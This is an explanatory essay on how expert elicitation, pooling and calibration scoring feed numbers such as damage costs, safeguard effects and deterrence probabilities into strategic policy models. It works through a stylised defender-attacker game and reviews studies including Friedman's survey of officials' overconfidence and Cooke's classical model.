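# Expert estimates of cost, mitigation and deterrence as inputs to strategic policy models

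## What strategic models need from experts

A strategic model is a mathematical description of a situation whose outcome depends on the choices of several actors who respond to one another. Analysts build such models of arms races, terrorism, climate agreements and competition between AI developers. Each model has parameters, which are numbers that analysts must supply, such as the cost of a catastrophe, the amount of harm a safeguard prevents, or the likelihood that a threat deters an attacker. Many of these numbers have not been measured, so analysts take them from published studies or from experts. Elicitation is a structured procedure for expressing an expert's uncertainty about a quantity in numbers, usually as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the quantity might take.

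The use of expert estimates in strategic models owes a good deal to the Cold War. In a 1951 study, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of RAND, a research institute founded to advise the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ran from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, and further rounds of questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. Nobody has been able to check whether the estimates became more accurate as they converged, and most of the numbers that strategic models need are similarly hard to check.

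### A defender and an attacker

A small game with invented numbers shows how strategic models use these parameters. A government can buy a safeguard for $1bn. An adversary sees whether it has done so and then decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability 0.5 without the safeguard and 0.3 with it, and a successful attack does damage *L*. Success is worth *v* to the adversary, and an attempt costs it *k* in resources and expected punishment, so it attacks when the chance of success exceeds *k*/*v*. The government does not know *k*/*v*, and its analysts judge every value between 0 and 5 equally likely. The probability of an attack is then 0.5/5, or 10%, without the safeguard and 0.3/5, or 6%, with it.

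Expected damage is 0.10 × 0.5 × *L* = 0.05*L* without the safeguard and 0.06 × 0.3 × *L* = 0.018*L* with it, so the safeguard reduces expected damage by 0.032*L*. A government that wants to minimise its expected losses should therefore buy the safeguard if it expects a successful attack to do more than about $31bn of damage.

The damage *L* and the $1bn price are both costs, but nobody can quote *L* the way a contractor can quote the price. The safeguard's mitigation effect, the proportion by which it lowers the probability or severity of the harm, is 40%, since an attack's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.3. (In climate policy, "mitigation" means cutting emissions.) Its deterrence effect, the fall in the probability that the adversary acts, is four percentage points. Either effect alone would save 0.02*L*, but together they save 0.032*L* rather than 0.04*L*, because mitigation saves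 nothing on attacks that have been deterred. An analyst who took the two savings from separate panels and added them would overstate the benefit by a quarter.

That leaves the attacker's values, *v* and *k*, and the attacker's beliefs. So far the attacker has known the true success rates. If the attacker may be wrong about them, two numbers have to replace the single figure of 0.3. The actual chance that an attack gets past the safeguard determines how much damage the government suffers, and the chance the attacker assigns to it determines whether an attack happens at all. These can differ, since a safeguard installed in secret mitigates without deterring, while a dummy camera only deters, at least until someone finds out. Both numbers are inputs to the game. An engineer who has tested the device can estimate the first, but the second should come from someone who knows the adversary. If a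 questionnaire only asks "how effective is the safeguard?", some experts will give the first number and some the second.

Questions about beliefs also carry a second layer of uncertainty. An analyst may be 70% sure that the attacker puts the chance of success below 0.4. The 70% is the analyst's probability and the 0.4 refers to the attacker's, so they enter the model at different points. Analysts can avoid this complication by asking experts directly for the probability of an attack. Or they can derive it, as the example does, from uncertainty about the opponent's aims, beliefs and means, an approach known as adversarial risk analysis. The derivation takes more questions, but it lets critics see which answers produced the 6%.

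### From a question to a distribution

Much of the methodology for eliciting expert estimates comes from health and food safety, where data are limited in similar ways. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), by the statistician Tony O'Hagan, describes one case from start to finish. In July 2014 he ran a workshop for a UK Department of Health project on how common long-term illness would be among people over 85 in 2035.

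The first step is to define a quantity that somebody could in principle observe. Nobody can observe a deterrence effect directly, because it is the difference between what would happen with a safeguard and without it, and only one of these will occur. Treatment effects in medicine pose the same problem. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises medical researchers to ask about each treatment separately instead of asking for odds ratios. Experts estimate how many patients, "out of 20 patients you see", would have the outcome. The analogous question about deterrence would ask how many of 20 comparable groups would attempt an attack with the safeguard, and how many without it. The expert's first answer will influence the second, so the analyst should not treat the two as independent.

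Questions need careful wording because ambiguity is easy to miss. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed every question beforehand, but two still turned out to be ambiguous, and the answers to them varied widely as a result. Splitting a quantity into components can also help. The number of illnesses in 2035, for example, is the product of the present rate, the future population and the change in the rate. Decent data existed for everything except the change, so O'Hagan's experts judged only that. This works if learning one component would not change anyone's view of the others.

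O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts for a workshop, none of whom will simply defer to another member. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that publication records and years of experience predict experts' accuracy poorly. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for a professional society in health economics, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) warn of motivational bias, which arises when an expert is invested in a particular outcome. This bias is hard to avoid in security, because the people who know most about a threat often work for organisations whose income depends on it.

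Experts also need a dossier of the evidence, so that they do not rely on whatever comes to mind first. They need training too, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) learned when it first tried to elicit distributions by email. O'Hagan reports that the attempt failed because the experts had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

Analysts usually ask experts for quantiles. A quantile is a value with a stated probability of lying above the truth, so an expert whose 95% quantile for *L* is $50bn thinks there is one chance in twenty that the damage would be greater. Analysts usually choose the 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles. Asking for quantiles lets the analyst avoid suggesting values for the quantity, which can influence the expert's answers. On ten of his training courses, O'Hagan asked participants for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million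 Muslims in 2011, and for the probability that they had more than 2 million. Participants who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The order of the questions can also help the analyst. In O'Hagan's procedure, experts first state the lowest and highest plausible values, so that they think about the whole range before choosing a middle value.

O'Hagan doubts that people can judge 5% and 95% quantiles at all. He asked one class for a taxi journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and for one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever question came first. The class was small, but the result suggests that people may take "95%" to mean little more than "very likely". He prefers to ask for the median and the quartiles, which cut the range into four equally likely parts.

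Next the analyst fits a standard curve to the answers and shows the experts what it implies. In the 2014 workshop, O'Hagan rejected a first, symmetrical curve because the group's judgements were lopsided. The replacement gave no probability to a fall of more than 2% in the rate of illness, and the experts decided this was acceptable when told of it. If several experts took part, the analyst must combine their views into one distribution, either by pooling them with a formula or by having the experts agree on one. The last step is to record the exercise, and O'Hagan admits a gap in his own record. The group gave only a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, though all but one of its members had individually put it at 25% or more. He questioned them and they had reasons, but nobody wrote the reasons down. He concedes that a reader of the record will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

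### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The bomb study was the first use of what became the Delphi method. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it openly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* once the secrecy had lapsed. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a statistical summary of everyone's anonymous answers, and answer again. The version in Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, has four questionnaires and requires anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half to defend or revise it. Dalkey (1968) found in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions nearly always converge. But a rule that asks only the outliers to justify themselves would produce convergence whether or not the middle was right. RAND, which invented Delphi, also published an early and severe critique of it, *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) judged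 conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. EFSA's modern version asks for distributions instead of single estimates, stops after a fixed number of rounds, and averages the answers if experts still disagree.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies within the bounds. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons with a facilitator, and answer alone again, and the analyst averages these second answers. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and have found 15 minutes of discussion enough for two quantities. Hemming and colleagues tested the whole procedure by email on the reef questions, whose true answers became known within months. Group averages almost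 always beat individuals, and the second round improved the estimates further, partly because experts corrected plain mistakes. One participant had predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per survey tow and changed this to 0.6; the survey found 0.14. The four questions don't specify whether a "best estimate" is a mean, a median or a most likely value, or how the remaining probability divides above and below the bounds, so a modeller has to add assumptions the expert never made to turn the answers into a distribution.

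SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, uses a facilitator to help a group of experts settle on one distribution. The experts write down their judgements privately, reveal them, and argue about the differences. The facilitator then asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts can settle on an answer without agreeing with one another. O'Hagan, who developed the method with Jeremy Oakley, has never known a group fail to do this. He considers it an advantage that the result is at least notionally somebody's opinion, unlike a pooled distribution. SHELF is widely used in medicine. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, found some variant of it in over half of the clinical-trial publications they mapped. The method depends heavily on the facilitator,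 who has to restrain loud members and draw out quiet ones. The SHELF website suggests that an untrained facilitator could run a competent elicitation by following the documents carefully, but O'Hagan's article requires an experienced one. Soares and colleagues add that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow.

Soares and colleagues found little to no evidence for preferring one procedure over another. A proper trial would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, to estimate quantities in their own field whose true values later became known. Such a trial is feasible for predictions about a reef but not for estimates of the damage from an attack that may never happen, so in that case the choice of procedure has to depend on the circumstances. When experts may mean different things by the same word, as they easily can with "cost" or "deterrence",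 a procedure that lets them talk to each other has an obvious advantage.

### Two experts on one cost

Suppose two experts have estimated the damage *L* in the game. Expert A's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are $2bn, $10bn and $50bn, and Expert B's are $20bn, $40bn and $80bn.

A lognormal distribution suits both. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, which fits costs that can be several times larger or smaller than expected but never negative. The 95% quantile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln(50/10)/1.645, or 0.98, for Expert A. The fit is exact because A's upper and lower quantiles are both a factor of five from the median. Experts' answers rarely fit exactly, and software then finds the closest curve. The mean of a lognormal is the median times exp(σ²/2). For A this gives about $16bn,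 compared with a median of $10bn, because the rare enormous losses raise the average. The game multiplies probabilities by damage, so the mean is the right input. An analyst who entered A's "best guess" of $10bn would understate the expected damage by more than a third.

O'Hagan's doubt about extreme quantiles also applies most strongly to the mean. If A's range of $2bn to $50bn captures only 80% of A's uncertainty, not 90%, the standard deviation rises to 1.26 and the mean to $22bn, but the median does not change.

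For Expert B, the standard deviation is 0.42 and the mean is about $44bn. Two formulas are commonly used to combine experts' estimates. Linear pooling averages the densities, which are the heights of the two curves at each value of *L*. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the densities, takes the square root of the product when the experts have equal weight, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

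| | 5% | Median | 95% | Mean | Chance that damage is below $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | $2bn | $10bn | $50bn | $16bn | 50% |
| Expert B | $20bn | $40bn | $80bn | $44bn | under 0.1% |
| Linear pool | $3bn | $26bn | $73bn | $30bn | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | $13bn | $32bn | $79bn | $37bn | 2% |

Linear pooling takes an equal-weight average of the two experts' probabilities, so any value that either expert finds plausible stays plausible. A's 50% chance of damage below $10bn contributes 25 percentage points to the pooled probability. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the experts' probabilities, so a value keeps a substantial probability only if both experts allow it, and B all but rules out damage below $10bn. Multiplying also gives more weight to the more certain expert. On the logarithmic scale, the centre of the pool is an average of the two experts' centres, weighted by the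 inverse of their variances, and B gets 84% of the weight because B's range is narrower. Nobody chose this weight, which is reasonable if B is more certain because B knows more, but too high if B is merely overconfident, as experts often are.

The choice of formula reverses the decision here. With a mean of $30bn, the safeguard saves 0.032 × $30bn, or $0.96bn, slightly less than its price of $1bn, but with a mean of $37bn it saves $1.2bn. A policy that depended on the chance of minor damage, such as the design of an insurance fund, would be even more sensitive to the formula, because that chance is 25% in one pool and 2% in the other. The formula would matter little if the experts roughly agreed, since identical distributions give the same pool either way.

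McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, found no established theory of how to combine experts' opinions. They do report one mathematical result that counts against linear pooling. If every expert's distribution is well calibrated, the average of the distributions is too wide, because it adds the experts' disagreement to uncertainty they had already stated correctly. The extra width may be welcome when experts are overconfident. Linear pooling seems safer when A and B hold rival theories, one of which is probably wrong, and logarithmic pooling seems safer when they have read the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh it. The IDEA protocol recommends a third option, averaging the quantiles, which gives $11bn, $25bn and $65bn. Jiang and colleagues call the evidence on the performance of quantile averaging mixed.

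Before choosing a formula to pool the estimates, an analyst should find out why B's lowest plausible figure is twice A's median. Perhaps A counted only repairs, while B also counted lost trade. If so, they answered different questions, and a pooled figure would estimate neither the cost of repairs nor the cost of repairs plus lost trade.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the model

Whether such distributions deserve trust depends first on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An expert who gives 80% intervals for ten quantities is well calibrated if about eight of the intervals contain the true value. This is easy to achieve with absurdly wide intervals, so Hemming and colleagues also score interval width. Analysts can measure calibration only on questions with known answers. Some ask experts seed questions, whose answers the analysts know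 or will soon know but the experts do not, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

Monte Carlo simulation turns the distributions for the inputs into a distribution of model results. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input at random, solves the game with those values, stores the result and repeats this thousands of times. Inputs that depend on one another must be drawn together. If only *L* varies, the safeguard saves more than it costs in about 42% of draws from the linear pool and 52% of draws from the logarithmic one. The government must decide before it learns *L*, so it cannot buy the safeguard only in the cases where it saves more than it costs. A simulation that solves each run as if the players had seen the drawn values gives them information that the real players lack.

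Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to changes in the output, which can save experts a good deal of time. EFSA's guidance, as O'Hagan describes it, starts with a quick best estimate and a rough range for every input. The analyst then moves one input at a time across its range and keeps full elicitation for those that change the output most. In the game, raising the damage estimate, *L*, from $3bn to $73bn raises the saving from $0.1bn to $2.3bn. Raising the attacker's chance of beating the safeguard from 0.2 to 0.4, with the attacker aware of the change, lowers the saving from about $1.3bn to $0.5bn. Both ranges of savings include the $1bn price, so both inputs need more than a quick guess, but the damage estimate should get more of the experts' time because it changes the saving more. Moving one input at a time misses the effect of several being wrong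 together, which variance-based measures capture by varying all the inputs at once.

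## How well calibrated national security officials are

National security officials seldom put numbers on their judgements, and the judgements that matter most are often secret, so for a long time nobody could say how well calibrated the officials were. To measure this, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, offered four military colleges a survey for their courses, with individual feedback for every student. The colleges were the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 estimates. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the results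 do not come only from people who like answering such surveys.

Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the estimates were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Most officials answered in percentages, but a randomly selected group chose from fixed phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain".

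When officials gave a statement an 80% chance of being true, it was true 55% of the time. Statements they put at 90% were true 57% of the time, and those at 95% were true 62% of the time. When officials were certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better, though on different questions. Events they put at 95% happened about 85% of the time. Members of the public who took one of the War College surveys online were roughly as overconfident as the officials.

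Friedman scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the statement is true or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.335. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But a 90% answer that is right 57% of the time scores 0.354 on average, while answering 57% instead would score 0.245. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

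### False positives

The officials overestimated at the high end of the scale more than they underestimated at the low end. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, an error of 33 percentage points, while those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points. The wording of the questions could have caused this difference, so Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one version at random. Half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should sum to 100%. They summed to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the 280 questions.

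Officials tend to believe whatever statement they are asked about. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or that they simply like to agree. In his example, American analysts in 2002 concentrated on whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. He recommends asking how to divide probability among several explanations instead of asking about one.

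The wording effect, about five percentage points per question, is small compared with the overconfidence, but it matters for deterrence. A panel asked "will the threat deter them?" will probably imply a higher chance that deterrence works than a panel asked "will they attack anyway?". An analyst can test for this by giving each version to half the experts and checking whether the two groups' answers sum to 100%.

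### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a brief warning against overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better with less certainty, with a graph of the results. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not seen the warning. The improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation is impressive for two minutes of reading, but the trained group still did worse than someone answering 50% to every question.

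Nearly all the gain (91%) came from officials expressing less certainty. The training did not help them judge which of their answers deserved confidence. They took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Longer courses can have more lasting benefits. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments.

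Lowering people's certainty improves their calibration only if they were overconfident to begin with. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of cities and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their intervals were far too narrow before the course and improved after it. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

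### Giving numbers and receiving them

Precise numbers could do harm both when experts supply them to a policy model and when decision makers use its results. People in intelligence agencies often worry that a figure such as 65% looks more scientific than it is and encourages rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials and about 3,000 members of the public. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, and some also read about a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. One group saw the chances of success and harm in words, the other in percentages.

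Percentages made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support also fell among the public. In the War College sample of 208, it fell by only 0.10 overall, well within chance, so the evidence for caution among officials comes mainly from one scenario in one sample. There was no sign in any sample that percentages made people more reckless.

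In the second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves. War College officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose among seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The gap falls to 6% if the phrases are scored by what people usually mean by them, and it was not statistically significant among officials with better-than-median scores. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would remove much of the gap.

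Officials' overconfidence when they give numbers is a weak argument for eliciting words instead. Officials in the 2025 study who used phrases were also overconfident, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Vague phrases also make good forecasters less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the categories that common phrases imply, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate. A game-theoretic model also needs numbers, so an analyst who collects phrases has to choose the numbers for the experts.

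### Entering 90% or 57% in a game

Suppose the safeguard in the earlier game might not work. It costs $1bn and saves $1.2bn if it works, based on the logarithmic pool's mean damage of $37bn. If it fails, it saves nothing, and the attacker will know whether it works. An official puts the chance that it works at 90%, which gives an expected saving of about $1.1bn and means the government should buy it. Correcting that estimate to 57% reverses the decision, because the expected saving falls to about $0.7bn, less than the safeguard costs.

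The error grows when a model multiplies probabilities. If a plan needs three independent things to go right and an official gives each a 90% chance, the model will estimate a 73% chance of success. If each actually has a 57% chance, the plan's chance of success is only 19%.

An analyst should correct the chance that an attack succeeds for overconfidence, but leave the adversary's own estimate of that chance uncorrected, because the adversary will act on it. Suppose the adversary's officials are as overconfident as those in Friedman's sample, and think an attack has a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 57%. In the game, the probability of an attack is then 0.9/5, or 18%, and expected damage is 0.18 × 0.57 × *L*, or about 0.10*L*. Correcting both numbers would give 0.065*L*, and correcting neither would give 0.16*L*. Friedman's sample may not represent a particular adversary, since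 it excludes countries, such as China, that do not send officials to NATO-linked colleges.

### Whether the correction carries over

Recalibration replaces stated probabilities with observed frequencies. It has worked fairly well where forecasters repeatedly answer similar questions, and Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, extended it from single probabilities to whole distributions, using data from a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. There is also some reason to expect overconfidence to carry over from one kind of question to another. Friedman found overconfidence across many subjects, and it was worse for forecasts than for facts. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that under 30 minutes of general training modestly improved business students' forecasts of American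 football games over the following weeks.

Studies of real intelligence judgements, however, disagree about the direction of the error. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's finding that American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time, and a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner in which American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. The largest of the three studies he cites found the opposite error to his own. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The unit's analysts had recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and experts from outside the unit later judged what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and the forecasts were underconfident. Mandel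 and Barnes corrected them with the formula

*t* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

where *p* is the stated probability, *t* the corrected one, and *a* a number chosen to fit the data. Values of *a* above 1 push probabilities towards 0 or 1. The best fit was 2.2, which turns 90% into 99%. To turn 90% into Friedman's 57%, *a* would have to be about 0.13, and the formula would then turn 10% into 43%, though the observed figure was 32%. A single symmetrical correction cannot remove the bias towards false positives.

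The same stated 90% could therefore become 57% or 99%, depending on which group's record the analyst uses to adjust it. The two groups worked under different conditions. Friedman's officials quickly answered questions somebody else had chosen, and he regards the results as a measure of intuition. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own specialities, and their managers reviewed every forecast. Experts in an elicitation workshop fall somewhere in between, because they have a dossier and can argue with colleagues, but no manager reviews their estimates. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the Canadian correction.

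Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, note that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, perhaps because they expect a test of medium difficulty and adjust too little when it is harder or easier. They advise recalibrating only when the conditions match those in which the error was measured. Nobody can say whether a question about a deterrence effect or the cost of a catastrophe is hard or easy in this sense, because the answers are never learned.

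They also prove that recalibration has a logical limit. Suppose an expert thinks an attacker is equally likely to choose any of ten cities, so gives each 10%. Applying Friedman's results would turn each 10% into 32%, for a total of 320%. Rescaling the total to 100% gives each city 10% again, which undoes the correction. In general, if an expert's probabilities are consistent and can be divided finely enough, no correction based only on the stated number can change them and keep them consistent. The proof does not rule out correcting officials whose answers were inconsistent, as the 110% totals suggest Friedman's were. But their answers depend on how the questions are asked, so the right correction would too.

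A more practical problem is that Friedman's advice to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10% does not suit rare events such as terrorist attacks. It makes sense for his paired questions, where one version of each pair was true. About half the statements officials saw were therefore true, and an official who knew nothing did well to answer 50%. If an analyst raised the game's 10% chance of an attack to 32%, expected damage without the safeguard would more than triple, from 0.05*L* to 0.16*L*, with no new information about the adversary. An expert with little information should move towards the historical frequency of such attacks, where there is one.

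A correction borrowed from another study can also change an expert's estimate of a deterrence effect or a cost substantially. If an official gives an attack a 90% chance without a threat and 10% with it, the deterrence effect is 80 points. Replacing these probabilities with Friedman's frequencies, 57% and 32%, shrinks the effect to 25 points. Expert A's 90% interval for the cost of the damage ran from $2bn to $50bn. When Kelly and Mandel's analysts estimated the populations of cities, about 56% of their 90% intervals contained the true value, averaged over the tests before and after training. If A's interval is no better, the mean of A's lognormal distribution rises from $16bn to about $88bn. On A's estimate alone, applying the analysts' error rate changes the original safeguard, which was certain to work, from a bad purchase to a very good one.

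Recalibrating these inputs is therefore hard to justify unless the same experts have a record on closely related questions. Analysts also need such a record to weight experts by test scores. Without one, the modeller can work out how wrong an expert would have to be to change the decision. For example, the government should buy the doubtful safeguard only if its chance of working is above about 84%, so the modeller can ask an official who says 90% what evidence rules out 80%.

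## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An analyst can give experts a track record by testing them. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Experts answer the questions needed for the strategic model, along with ten or twenty seed questions from the same field. Their results on the seed questions determine each expert's weight in a linear pool. A poor result lowers an expert's weight but never alters the expert's own distribution.

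### The calibration score

Cooke measures calibration with a standard statistical test, which *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a summary based on his courses, sets out in full. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divides the possible values into four bins and in effect states the probability that the truth lies in each, *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Over *N* seed questions, the analyst finds the share *s* of true values that fell into each bin. The mismatch between the two sets of numbers is

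*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*),

summed over the four bins, where an empty bin adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, *D* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable exceeds *D*. It answers the question of how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

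With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose Expert A, who put the damage *L* between $2bn and $50bn, gets 2, 8, 7 and 3. Then *D* is 3.96 and the score is about 0.27. Five of the true values lie outside A's 90% intervals, compared with an expected two, but a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 has twelve misses, which gives a *D* of 30 and a score of about one in a million.

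Excessive caution also lowers an expert's score. If an expert's 90% intervals contain all 20 true values, with ten above the medians and ten below, the score is 0.24, because about two of the values should fall outside the intervals.

### From scores to weights

Cooke adds a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow intervals. For one question it is

*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*),

where *r* is the share of the total range that each bin takes up. The total range runs from the lowest to the highest value on the table, including the true value if the analyst knows it, plus a margin that is usually 10% at each end. For quantities that vary by large factors, the analyst can measure the range on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, A's quantiles for *L* score 0.10, and those of Expert B, who said $20bn, $40bn and $80bn, score 0.80. An expert's informativeness is the average over the questions.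 It depends on the other experts' answers, so it means nothing outside the panel.

An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and informativeness scores. Calibration affects the weight more, because calibration scores on one panel can differ by factors of thousands, while doubling the informativeness score requires intervals about half as wide. An expert who narrows their intervals to look knowledgeable will usually lose far more on calibration than they gain on informativeness.

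Suppose B's counts on the 20 questions are 4, 7, 6 and 3, which give a score of 0.026, and B's average informativeness is 1.2 while A's is 0.3. Multiplying each expert's score by their informativeness gives 0.080 for A and 0.031 for B, so A gets 72% of the weight and B gets 28%. The pooled mean for *L* is then about $24bn, compared with $30bn under equal weights. The government in the game should buy the safeguard only if the mean exceeds about $31bn, which would require B to have at least 55% of the weight.

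Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke needs the cut-off to make the weight a strictly proper scoring rule in the long run, meaning that experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. This requirement doesn't determine where the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different levels, treats each resulting pool as an expert answering the seed questions, and keeps the level at which the pool's product of scores is highest. Cooke also considered choosing whatever weights made the pool score best, but on real data those weights bore little relation to how well the individual experts had done.

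The procedure often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke maintains that the others have not been rejected, because the remaining experts already capture their views. That is hard to accept here, since any cut-off between 0.026 and 0.27 would leave only A and remove B's very different view of the damage.

### The Delft database

Few elicitation methods have produced as much data as the classical model. Analysts had completed 45 commissioned studies with it by 2006, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), and Cooke and a colleague published the results as the Delft database. Each study had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions. Later studies were more uniform. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed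 49 of them, with a total of 530 experts and 580 seed questions, on subjects from volcanoes to invasive carp.

Only 140 of the 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. All 530 were specialists answering questions in their own fields, so poor calibration is not limited to quick survey answers like those Friedman collected from officials. Most panels still had one or two members who scored above 0.05, and the best and worst scores in a study usually differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

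Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 of the newer studies, scoring each method by the product of its calibration and informativeness. Performance weights scored higher in 32 studies, and their score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights. Even giving all the weight to the best-scoring expert beat equal weights, by a factor of 1.8.

These comparisons favor the method because they measure performance with the same product that was used to set the weights, and on the same questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this point about similar earlier tests. Good results on those questions don't show that the weights would help with others.

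### Testing the weights on other questions

The true answers to the target questions rarely become known, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions instead. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest and predicted the answer to the missing one. Performance weights predicted better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then to 40 and found none. Colson and Cooke argue that the procedure is biased against performance weights. Removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight in the pool used to predict that question.

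They preferred to set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and score the pool on the other 20%, averaging over every possible split. With ten questions there are 45 splits. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least that many wins would be 0.001. In the larger set, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights won in 42 of 49 studies, for which the same probability is about two in ten million.

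The advantage of performance weights comes entirely from narrower distributions. On held-out questions, their calibration score averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, but they were much more informative. For a model of catastrophes, a government worried about the upper tail could reasonably prefer equal weights, which give wider and slightly better calibrated distributions.

These tests also still use Cooke's own scoring method. Eggstaff and colleagues applied a simpler measure to the older studies by checking which pool's median was closer to the true value. Colson and Cooke report that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back questions. This result does not depend on Cooke's scores, but the evidence is weaker than the number of predictions implies, because they reuse a much smaller number of questions in different splits.

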